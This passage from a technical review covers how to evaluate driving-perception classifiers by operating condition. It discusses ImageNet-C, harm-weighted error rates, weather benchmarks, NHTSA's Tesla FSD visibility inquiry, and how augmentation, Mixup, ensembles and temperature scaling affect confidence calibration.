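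In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise the relevant conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 items, such as types of weather, road markings and causes of poor visibility. GPT-4o identified 40% of the images correctly when the prompt simply listed all the items. Accuracy rose to 73% when the task was divided among five specialised prompts with instructions to reason step by step. In a comparison of four models using the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73% overall, but only 69% for weather.

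Ünal and colleagues judge this insufficient for use on board, where a missed condition could let the system operate outside its scope. The best prompt also needs five model calls and more than 24,000 tokens of text per image. Newer models are probably more accurate, but the cost and delay of several calls per image would still be an obstacle in a moving car. Ünal and colleagues see more immediate uses offline, such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct the remaining errors.

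## The case for judging each operating condition separately

A representative test set can give the correct average error rate while a dangerous weakness goes unnoticed. In the invented example with four conditions, the classifier misreads 40% of images taken through a steamed-up lens, yet these images account for only about 9% of its errors in operation. Even if it misread all of them, its overall accuracy would fall only from 95.75% to 95.15%, and it would still make fewer errors on these images than on clear-weather images (100 against 160 per 10,000 images of all kinds).

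The average also applies to only one mix of conditions. Steam may affect 1% of a fleet's images but 10% of those from a car that spends every night by the sea. With the other conditions in their usual proportions, that car's error rate would be 7.5% instead of 4.25%. An engineer can work this out, and do the same for a wet autumn or a new country, from the error rate in each condition but not from the average alone.

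Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In clear weather, voting over successive views of a sign can correct a single wrong answer, but steam may spoil every view, so an error under steam is more likely to affect how the car drives.

A developer can avoid averaging by tabulating the error rate for each condition at each severity. The table shows where a classifier fails, but it is not enough to rank two classifiers that fail under different conditions or to determine whether either is safe enough. To do either, the developer has to combine the rates or set limits on them.

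### Equal weights in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. They add up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ of a corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

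$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for differences in difficulty, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. It also makes one percentage point of error count for more under an easy corruption than under a hard one. In the table, all columns after the first are percentages of AlexNet's errors.

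| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Brightness | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Frosted-glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 97 | 97 | 101 | 101 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 69 | 78 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| VGG-19 with BatchNorm | 25.8% | 81.6 | 61 | 69 | 80 | 84 | 94 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 78 | 78 | 89 |

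VGG-19 has a lower mean corruption error than ResNet-18 but does worse under frosted-glass blur. SqueezeNet beats AlexNet on clean images and in fog but has a higher mean, partly because it does poorly under JPEG compression, where it scores 134. A network with few errors on clean images also tends to have few on corrupted ones. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error from each corruption error rate before dividing. By this relative measure, networks hardly improved from AlexNet to ResNet.

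Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in the real world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

The mean corruption error weights all corruptions equally, rather than by how often they occur on the road. Frosted-glass blur counts as much as fog, and rain is not included. The five severity levels also count equally, although drizzle is more common than a downpour. A network's mean corruption error can therefore improve while its expected performance on the road gets worse.

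Equal weights suit the benchmark's purpose, which is to compare networks on corruptions they have not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, whereas a car maker has good reason to train on every deficit it expects. Another reason for equal weights is that the true distribution of conditions may be unknown. As Wiles and colleagues point out, weighting data correctly requires that distribution, so researchers often assume a uniform one.

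### The worst condition and the harm of an error

The error rate in the worst condition, $\max_c E_c$, is a stricter measure. No mix of the listed conditions can produce a higher overall error rate, so this limit still holds when the weather changes, as long as the error rate within each condition stays the same. The measure is less strict than a test with adversarial attacks, because it averages over the inputs within each condition.

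A developer can also weight each error rate by how often the condition occurs and how much harm an error does:

$$\text{Expected harm} = \sum_c \pi_c\, h_c\, E_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of condition $c$ in operation and $h_c$ is the average harm from an error in it.

The choice of measure can decide which classifier looks better. Model A, the classifier from the example, is wrong on 2% of clear images and 40% of steamed ones. Model B, the alternative described earlier, is wrong on 3% of clear images and 25% of steamed ones. The table is based on two assumptions: a baseline network has twice model A's error rate in every condition, and an error under steam does ten times as much harm as any other error.

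| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the operating mix | 4.25% | 4.90% |
| Mean corruption error (rain, darkness and steam) | 50% | 43.8% |
| Error rate in the worst condition | 40% | 25% |
| Harm per 10,000 images in operation | 785 | 715 |

Model A is better only on the error rate over the operating mix. In 10,000 images, model B makes 80 more errors in clear weather and 15 fewer under steam. Model B is therefore safer if an error under steam does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as one in clear weather. Somebody has to estimate that ratio, and the estimate will be rough.

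Aviation guidance already sets lower limits on the probability of failures with more severe effects, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A failure that slightly reduces safety margins may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Its limit is fairly lenient because pilots also look out for the signs themselves. Missed signs are allowed to prevent the warning in 4 out of 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each sign because a flight encounters two such signs on average.

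The system examines 12 images during each approach and needs a set number of detections to confirm a sign. If one detection were enough and misses were independent, it could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit, since $0.49^{12}$ is about 0.0002. But fog can hide a sign in all 12 images. If that happened on 1% of approaches, the system's failure rate would be at least 50 times the limit, however well it performed on the rest. The system can meet the limit only if conditions in which it always fails make up at most one approach in 5,000.

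### Results by weather

The losses in real bad weather can be large. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, as Hammam and colleagues did in their rain tests.

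| Detector | Score in clear weather | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Weather Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

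The index in the last column is the average score in the four adverse conditions divided by the score in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues rate Faster R-CNN "moderately robust" because its index is 0.80, although it loses half its score at night. YOLO11m has a lower index but scores higher in all four adverse conditions (0.317 at night, against 0.278 for Faster R-CNN). A low score in clear weather raises the index, so a developer who used it to choose between the two would pick Faster R-CNN, which scores lower in clear weather and in all four adverse conditions.

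Even a result for a single condition is an average over different kinds of objects. At night, the detectors lost 22 to 34% of their score on cars, 35 to 49% on people, 77 to 88% on buses and 73 to 91% on trucks. All four classes count equally in the overall score, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. Weighting YOLO11m's class scores by the number of objects at night gives a loss of 26% instead of 54%. Both figures are valid, but the 54% depends heavily on the 22 trucks.

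The clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so differences in cameras and locations may have contributed to the losses that Mahin and colleagues attribute to the conditions alone. Three detectors did at least as well in fog as in clear weather, which suggests that the fog was thin or that ACDC is otherwise easier. A test on clear-weather images from ACDC would help separate these effects. The ranking of the four conditions, with night far behind the rest, is probably more reliable than the size of each loss.

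YOLO11m detected 55% of people in clear weather but only 36% at night, and confidence scores would not have revealed this drop. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. It stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three YOLO detectors. But calibration error covers only the objects a detector reports, so it leaves out the people a detector misses.

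Breaking results down by condition can also help locate a fault. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a traffic-sign system on videos of dense traffic, rain, unlit rural roads and unfamiliar signs. On the unlit roads, most of the performance loss came from missed signs rather than misclassified ones. Adding more rain and darkness to the classifier's training data would therefore do little to solve the main problem there.

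The videos also differed in how often signs appeared, from 13% of frames on the dark rural roads to 71% in dense traffic. If a developer wants the error rate per sign, weighting these two conditions by driving time would give the rural roads about five times too much weight relative to dense traffic. These figures are only indicative because there was one video per condition.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

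The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating crashes in poor visibility that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne particles, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

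On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents. The investigation was still open in August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its 24 answers. No recall appears to have followed.

Nine crashes would hardly affect an average over millions of vehicles, but they suggest a specific weakness. They are not enough to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in either condition. The agency also suspects that limits in Tesla's data and labels led to under-reporting.

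NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in each condition (clear, fog, smoke and glare), along with measures of severity such as fog density. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train, validate and test the warning software. But it requests mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather, so those figures alone will not give a crash rate in fog.

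### Who draws the conditions

The worst condition depends on how an engineer groups the images. If rain and steam form one category, model A's error rate on it in operation is 12.3%, and the worst condition is darkness, at 15%. If the engineer instead separates light steam from heavy steam, and the error rates are 20% and 60% on equal numbers of images, the worst condition for the same classifier is heavy steam. A developer who wants a good result has an incentive to use broad categories, while a critic can keep dividing until a category contains a single misread image and has an error rate of 100%.

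The choice of attributes also matters. The detector in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* had an average precision of 0.90 for signs that appear large in the image but only 0.51 for small ones, a gap that a breakdown by weather alone would not reveal. NHTSA counts a condition as reduced visibility only if the vehicle cannot clear it. This can leave out ordinary rain and darkness, because cars have wipers and headlights. The definition may suit an inquiry into driver warnings, but night was the worst condition in the tests by Mahin and colleagues.

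Deriving the operating conditions from hazards makes the choice of conditions less arbitrary. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. It starts from a failure, such as not detecting a pedestrian, traces the events that could lead to it, and sets measurable boundaries for the conditions involved. Rain counts as heavy above 0.77 cm per hour, for example, and the densest of five fog classes has visibility below 60 metres. The classes for rain, fog, snow, ambient light, vehicle lighting and speed already allow 1,350 combinations, so a developer would still have to group the combinations.

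Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then redraw the boundaries with a decision tree fitted to simulated drives. One of the tree's splits is at about 44 km/h, in the middle of their original medium-speed class (31 to 60 km/h), so that class combined speeds that the tree separates. An engineer still has to review the result, because two of the published rules contradict each other for some speeds above 57 km/h. Any such search will also find groups that did badly by chance, so a newly found condition needs to be tested on new images.

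Developers still need to know how often each condition occurs, even when the conditions are well chosen. Like the expected risk, Pai's probability of failure weights each error by how often the input occurs. Without these frequencies, a developer cannot check a limit per flight hour or per kilometre, or decide how many extra errors in clear weather to accept in exchange for fewer errors under steam. Even if model B misread 24% of clear images, it would still score better than model A on the worst-condition measure, although its error rate in operation would be about 22%.

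A developer can guard against both failures by setting a maximum error rate for each condition and a limit on overall expected harm. With a maximum of 30% per condition, model A would fail because of steam, whatever its average. If no available model meets the maximum for a condition, the developer can exclude it from the operational design domain. The car must then recognise that condition early enough to hand over control or stop. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's system can do this.

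## What augmentation does to a classifier's stated confidence

A car that has to slow down or hand over control after an unreliable reading needs an estimate of how reliable each reading is. The easiest estimate to obtain is the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted class, or one minus its stated uncertainty. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence indicates. Augmentation can make confidence too low or too high, and the mix of test images can make underconfidence look like overconfidence, or the reverse.

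### The same confidence for clear and degraded images

Suppose a classifier states 90% confidence for every image but is right on 97% of clear images and 70% of degraded ones. On a test set with equal shares of both, it is right 83.5% of the time and looks overconfident. If only 5% of the images are degraded, it is right about 95.7% of the time and looks underconfident. If 26% are degraded, it is right about 90% of the time and looks calibrated, although its confidence is still too low for clear images and too high for degraded ones.

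A developer might correct the classifier by setting its confidence to its average accuracy on the test set. The table shows confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Stated confidence | Clear images | Degraded images | Equal shares | 5% degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (uncorrected) | −7 | +20 | +6.5 | −5.65 |
| 83.5% (corrected on equal shares) | −13.5 | +13.5 | 0 | −12.15 |
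| 95.65% (corrected on 5% degraded) | −1.35 | +25.65 | +12.15 | 0 |
| 97% for clear, 70% for degraded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 5% of images in operation are degraded, the correction based on equal shares more than doubles the classifier's underconfidence in operation. The correction based on the operating mix is right on average but worsens overconfidence on degraded images. Only confidence that depends on the condition removes both errors.

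Most studies measure such gaps by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the $n$ test images into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

All images in the example have the same confidence, so they fall into one bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. The ECE on equal shares is therefore 6.5%, although the confidence is off by 7 points on half of the images and by 20 on the rest. An engineer can avoid this cancellation by computing the ECE separately for each condition. The ECE also does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

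### How hard and blended images lower confidence

A network calibrated on a hard training mix will be underconfident on an easier one if it cannot distinguish the conditions. If the classifier above had learned from equal shares without recognising the degradation, the best single confidence for its training data would have been 83.5%, which is far too low for clear images. As in the faint-stroke example, the problem mainly arises with deficits that are hard to recognise.

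Mixup lowers confidence more directly, because it blends the labels along with the images:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

In Mixup, a blend of 70% stop sign and 30% speed limit sign gets a label with the same proportions. If the mixing weight $\lambda$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the larger share averages 75%, so the network is rarely trained on a fully certain label. Adding rain or steam to an image leaves its label unchanged, so this mechanism matters only to a developer who also uses Mixup.

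Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured mixup's effect on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. On clean images, mixup raised accuracy from 94.7% to 95.6%, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.3% to 14.0%. On corrupted images, it lowered the ECE from 17.6% to 12.4%, probably because ordinary networks are overconfident on those images and mixup reduces their confidence.

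NoisyMix, which adds noise and blends images inside the network, raised the ECE to 20.2% on clean images and 20.8% on corrupted ones. But on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 71.6% and lowered the ECE from 27.0% to 21.9%. Hu and colleagues reduced calibration error by penalising networks whose loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly. This lowered the ECE of Mixup on clean CIFAR-10 images to 7.5%, still more than twice that of ordinary training.

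Augmentation can lower confidence even when every label is certain, as Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, show for Bayesian neural networks. Such a network averages the predictions of many settings of its weights $\theta$. Settings count for more if they were plausible beforehand and explain the training labels well. Suppose that the training procedure shows the network one randomly chosen version of each image at a time, out of $K$ versions $t_1(x), \dots, t_K(x)$. The settings then follow this distribution:

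$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), \theta\big)^{1/K}$$

The exponent means each version counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. The versions add up to one full observation if the network treats them as the same image, but if it treats them as unrelated images, each one provides only a fraction of the evidence an unaltered image would. More varied augmentation should therefore cause more underconfidence.

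One can counteract this by raising each factor to the power $1/T$ with a "temperature" $T$ below 1, as if the network had seen each label $1/T$ times. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified calculation that treats all class probabilities as equally plausible beforehand. The average confidence in the correct label of a training image is then

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

for $C$ classes. With the 43 classes of the traffic-sign benchmark, this is 4.5% at $T=1$ and 71% at $T=0.01$. A real network's confidence can be very different, because its structure makes some predictions more plausible than others from the start.

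Kapoor and colleagues tested the prediction with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images over a wide range of temperatures. The best temperature for test images was about 1 with mirroring, between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, and at most 0.0001 with AugMix. More varied augmentation needed a stronger correction, as predicted. Ordinary training keeps only one setting of the weights, so the theory does not show that the same underconfidence occurs there.

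Kapoor and colleagues warn that counting every altered version as a separate observation causes the opposite error, because it overstates the evidence available to a Bayesian network. A developer who treats many calibration images of one sign as independent makes a similar error.

### How certain labels raise confidence

Suppose augmentation adds steam that hides the digits on a 30 sign but leaves the label unchanged. The network is then trained to answer "30" with full certainty for an image that nobody could read. With enough unreadable 30s and 80s in the training data, the best prediction for such an image would be 50% for each. But a network trained on few signs can memorise the label of each image, and may then be confident about new images that are just as unreadable.

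Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this risk on CIFAR-100 in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* They trained Wide ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, on rotated, slanted or recoloured images. Accuracy on clean images dropped as they allowed stronger distortions but kept the labels fully certain. It did not drop in this way with AutoLabel, their method for making labels less certain on more distorted images.

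AutoLabel groups altered images by how strong the alteration is. After each pass through the training data, it alters a separate set of validation images in the same way and measures the network's calibration on each group. It then adjusts $\tilde y$, the probability that the training label gives to the correct class:

$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \alpha \cdot \text{ECE} \cdot \text{sign}(\text{conf} - \text{acc})$$

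For example, suppose the network's accuracy on heavily altered images is 60% but its confidence is 90%, which gives an ECE of 30%. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the label for this group drops from 100% to 99.4% after one pass. It keeps falling as long as the network is overconfident, but never below the accuracy of 60%. AutoLabel divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. This is crude for traffic signs, because an unreadable 80 sign is more likely to be confused with a 30 sign than with a stop sign.

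Qin and colleagues compared AutoLabel with label smoothing, which lowers the certainty of every label by a fixed 1 or 2%. RandAug in the table is a variant of RandAugment that applies one operation at a random strength. All figures are ECEs in per cent.

| Training method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAug, certain labels | 4.1 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
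| RandAug, label smoothing | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| RandAug, AutoLabel | 1.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| AugMix, certain labels | 4.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| AugMix, label smoothing | 2.6 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| AugMix, AutoLabel | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Label smoothing alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement on CIFAR-100, so avoiding full certainty mattered more than matching the labels to the distortion, though matching also helped. Augmentation with fully certain labels was still better than no augmentation, so those labels cancelled only part of its benefit. A network of the same design without either method had an ECE of 6.1% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 17.6% on corrupted ones. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading alterations, was an exception because it raised the ECE on clean images to 8.0%.

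The choice of labels mattered more when data were scarce. When Qin and colleagues trained on only part of ImageNet, calibration became much worse with fully confident labels, but AutoLabel kept the ECE on clean images low. The traffic-sign study also had little training data, so fully confident labels on unreadable signs may be a greater risk there than on ImageNet.

### Why ensembles can make underconfidence worse

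An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks. Its confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

Here $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$. The two sides are equal if all networks give their highest probability to the same class. If one network gives 90% to "30" and another gives 90% to "80", their average cannot be more than 50% confident in either. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members. Averaging therefore helps if the members are overconfident, but adds to the calibration error if they are underconfident. For example, if the members are right on 95% of images at 90% confidence, and the ensemble is right on 97% at 88% confidence, the underconfidence grows from 5 to 9 points.

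In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found this with Mixup. They used Wide ResNets in several kinds of ensemble, including deep ensembles of four separate networks and BatchEnsembles, whose four members share most of their weights. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Ensemble and training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
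|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| BatchEnsemble, Mixup | 6.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| BatchEnsemble, class-adjusted Mixup | 1.2 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Deep ensemble, Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble, class-adjusted Mixup | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Deep ensemble, AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

Mixup made both kinds of ensemble more accurate, but it at least tripled their expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images. On corrupted images, their ECE fell. A developer who tested such an ensemble only on heavily degraded images would find it better calibrated than one trained without Mixup, even if it were worse calibrated in ordinary driving. The effect may also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, Mixup barely changed the ECE of a BatchEnsemble (2.0% without Mixup, 2.1% with it).

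Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to blended labels and report that AugMix, which does not blend labels, does not cause underconfidence in ensembles. The CIFAR-10 results support this. On CIFAR-100, however, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, so avoiding blended labels does not guarantee good calibration.

Wen and colleagues' remedy, class-adjusted Mixup, checks each class on validation images after every pass through the training data and applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. They suggest that the same idea could work for other groups, such as ages or genders. For a car, the groups could be quality deficits, so that Mixup would lower confidence in heavy rain but not in clear weather.

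Another way to protect calibration on ordinary images is to leave some of the training images unaltered. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) gives each member of an ensemble a different augmentation and randomly mixes in unaugmented images for this purpose. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, also altered only part of their training data, but they trained single networks. They tested four methods, including Mixup and RandAugment, on photographs of skin. All four lowered the ECE on ordinary test images, from 5.0% to 1.8–2.6% for a small network and from 2.1% to 1.7–2.0% for a larger one. But melanoma is rare in this collection, with only about 60 cases in the test set, so the ECE mostly reflects confidence on harmless moles.

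Mixup did worse in *AGVBench* (2026), a comparison of augmentation methods for recognising people by their veins. Some methods that alter single images lowered the ECE, but every Mixup-based method raised it. Many of the Mixup-trained networks were overconfident, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. A developer therefore cannot tell from the method alone whether a network will be overconfident or underconfident.

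### Corrections inherit the mix of their data

Developers often correct confidence after training by temperature scaling. This method divides the network's raw scores $z$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. With two possible answers, $T=2$ turns 90% confidence into 75%, and $T=0.5$ turns it into 98.8%. The developer picks the value that best fits a set of labelled validation images. Since the same $T$ applies to every image, the method cannot separate clear from degraded images if the network gives both the same scores.

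A correction fitted on heavily augmented validation images will suit that mix. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They made six versions of a set of 5,000 validation images, one unaltered and five with increasing pixelation, and fitted a single $T$ to all six together. On other corruptions, such as noise and blur, this $T$ gave better calibration than one fitted on clean images alone when the corruption was strong, but worse calibration when it was weak. This is consistent with the example with equal shares, since five sixths of the validation images were degraded.

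Salvador and colleagues also fitted a separate $T$ to each of the six versions. For each new batch of images, they used the $T$ from the version on which the network's average confidence was closest to its average on the batch. This improved calibration under strong corruption without harming it under weak corruption. The method needs no labels for the new images, and a random sample of 100 images gave similar results to the full test set.

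The approach was less reliable for other kinds of shift. On black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, it lowered the ECE from 22.3% to 10.7%, while a $T$ fitted on clean images achieved 16.1%. But on twelve shifts between artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, the average ECE rose slightly, from 14.0% to 14.3%. In four of the twelve, the result matched the clean correction's exactly, which suggests that the method chose the unaltered version. This can happen when a network stays confident while its accuracy falls. A rain sensor's reading doesn't depend on the network's confidence, which is an argument for basing the correction on measured conditions, as an uncertainty wrapper does.

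A confidence correction fitted only on clean images may do little for degraded ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied such a correction to networks that classify satellite images, and under moderate cloud the expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed (40.0% before, 40.3% after). *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that standard corrections often help on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but lose much of their effect when the corruption is severe. The paper's own method has a lower ECE at all five severity levels, but its error also rises with severity.

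Correcting underconfidence can be dangerous. In the invented example, a $T$ that raises confidence on clear images from 90% to 97% does the same on degraded images, where the network is right only 70% of the time. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a similar case with chest X-rays. Two networks were underconfident about two diagnoses on validation images from the collection they had trained on, so the best values of $T$ were between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays from another collection, this correction raised confidence in wrong answers for both networks and both diagnoses. This always happens with yes-or-no answers, because a $T$ below 1 raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. The correction also did not consistently improve the ECE on the new X-rays, which is a more informative result.

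A developer whose network is underconfident on clean images after heavy augmentation faces the same risk. The developer should check whether the network is also underconfident on degraded images before raising its confidence.

### Calibration under real shifts

Artificial corruptions may not represent real changes in the data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore compared calibration methods under real shifts, such as a new scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models on eight tasks using everyday, wildlife and medical images, but no driving images. They point out that a correction fitted on augmented validation images is limited by how well the augmentation imitates the real shift.

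Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. This trade-off appeared on five of the eight datasets and was clearest when Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the validation images used for the correction. The textures were unrelated to the task and only about a tenth as numerous as the ordinary validation images. For single networks, adding them improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets but sometimes substantially raised the ECE on familiar images.

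Training methods that discourage certainty had a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on very certain predictions. For networks trained from scratch and not corrected afterwards, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on two of those it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, but for them, too, discouraging certainty often worsened calibration on familiar images. As with Mixup, the likely explanation for this tradeoff is that lower confidence improves calibration where a network is overconfident and worsens it elsewhere.

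Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. They did not use Mixup, so this finding is compatible with the results of Wen and colleagues. Correcting each network before averaging worked better under shift than correcting the finished ensemble, but worse on familiar data in five of the eight datasets. One would expect this from the inequality above, since averaging well-calibrated networks tends to produce an underconfident ensemble.

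There is less evidence from driving, and it concerns weather more than augmentation. Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors only on clear daytime images, so their study shows how confidence behaves without heavy augmentation. The three YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated in all weather, but the ECE of one of the other two rose from 43.8% in clear weather to more than 53% in every adverse condition, including 57.9% at night. Detector design affected calibration far more than weather did. Repeating the test with rain and darkness added to the training images would show whether augmentation reduces calibration errors on the road.

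Well-calibrated confidence does not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which a correction improved a detector's calibration in artificial fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also reviews work by Oksuz and colleagues, whose detector erred mostly by missing objects when they tested it on a different collection of road images. Both groups used familiar validation images to set the confidence threshold for counting a detection, so neither can guarantee how many objects its detector will miss in fog or in a new location.

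## Whether a test set can be shown to represent operation

A test on representative images estimates the error rate on the road, but nobody has a complete record of how often rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens occurs. A developer has to estimate the operating distribution from partial data, then collect, make or reweight test images to match it. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, derive the need for this match from the theory of random samples, in which items are drawn independently from the distribution under study. GTSRB was recorded during about ten hours of daytime driving, so it is not a random sample of what a car will encounter in service.

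### Simulating conditions as often as they occur

*Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2019) describes how to add deficits to existing photographs at realistic frequencies. Earlier tools mostly applied one deficit at a time, or several without considering how they interact, and they ignored the circumstances that make a deficit likely.

Engineers first define where and when the system will operate, which in the paper's example is in any passenger car on a public road in Germany, at any time of day or year. They then list the deficits that can occur there, in three groups. Some concern the surroundings, such as darkness, rain, snow, haze and shadows. Others concern the sign, such as dirt, stickers, holes and faded colours. The rest concern the camera, such as steam or dirt on the lens, backlight, motion blur and poor focus.

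The engineers then model the causes by drawing a graph in which an arrow means "influences" and no path leads back to its start. Time influences the weather and the traffic. The car's position determines the type of road and whether there is a tunnel, a forest or a hill nearby. The car's speed and the wind determine the slant of the raindrops.

The engineers then attach probabilities to the arrows. In simplified form, the probability of a complete situation is a product:

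$$p(\text{time})\; p(\text{place} \mid \text{time})\; p(\text{weather} \mid \text{time, place})\; p(\text{deficits} \mid \text{time, place, weather})$$

The first factor comes from statistics on when people drive, the second from traffic data and the public map OpenStreetMap, and the third from the German weather service's historical records. Where no data exist, experts estimate the probabilities, such as those for a car's speed at a given place or the amount of dirt on a sign.

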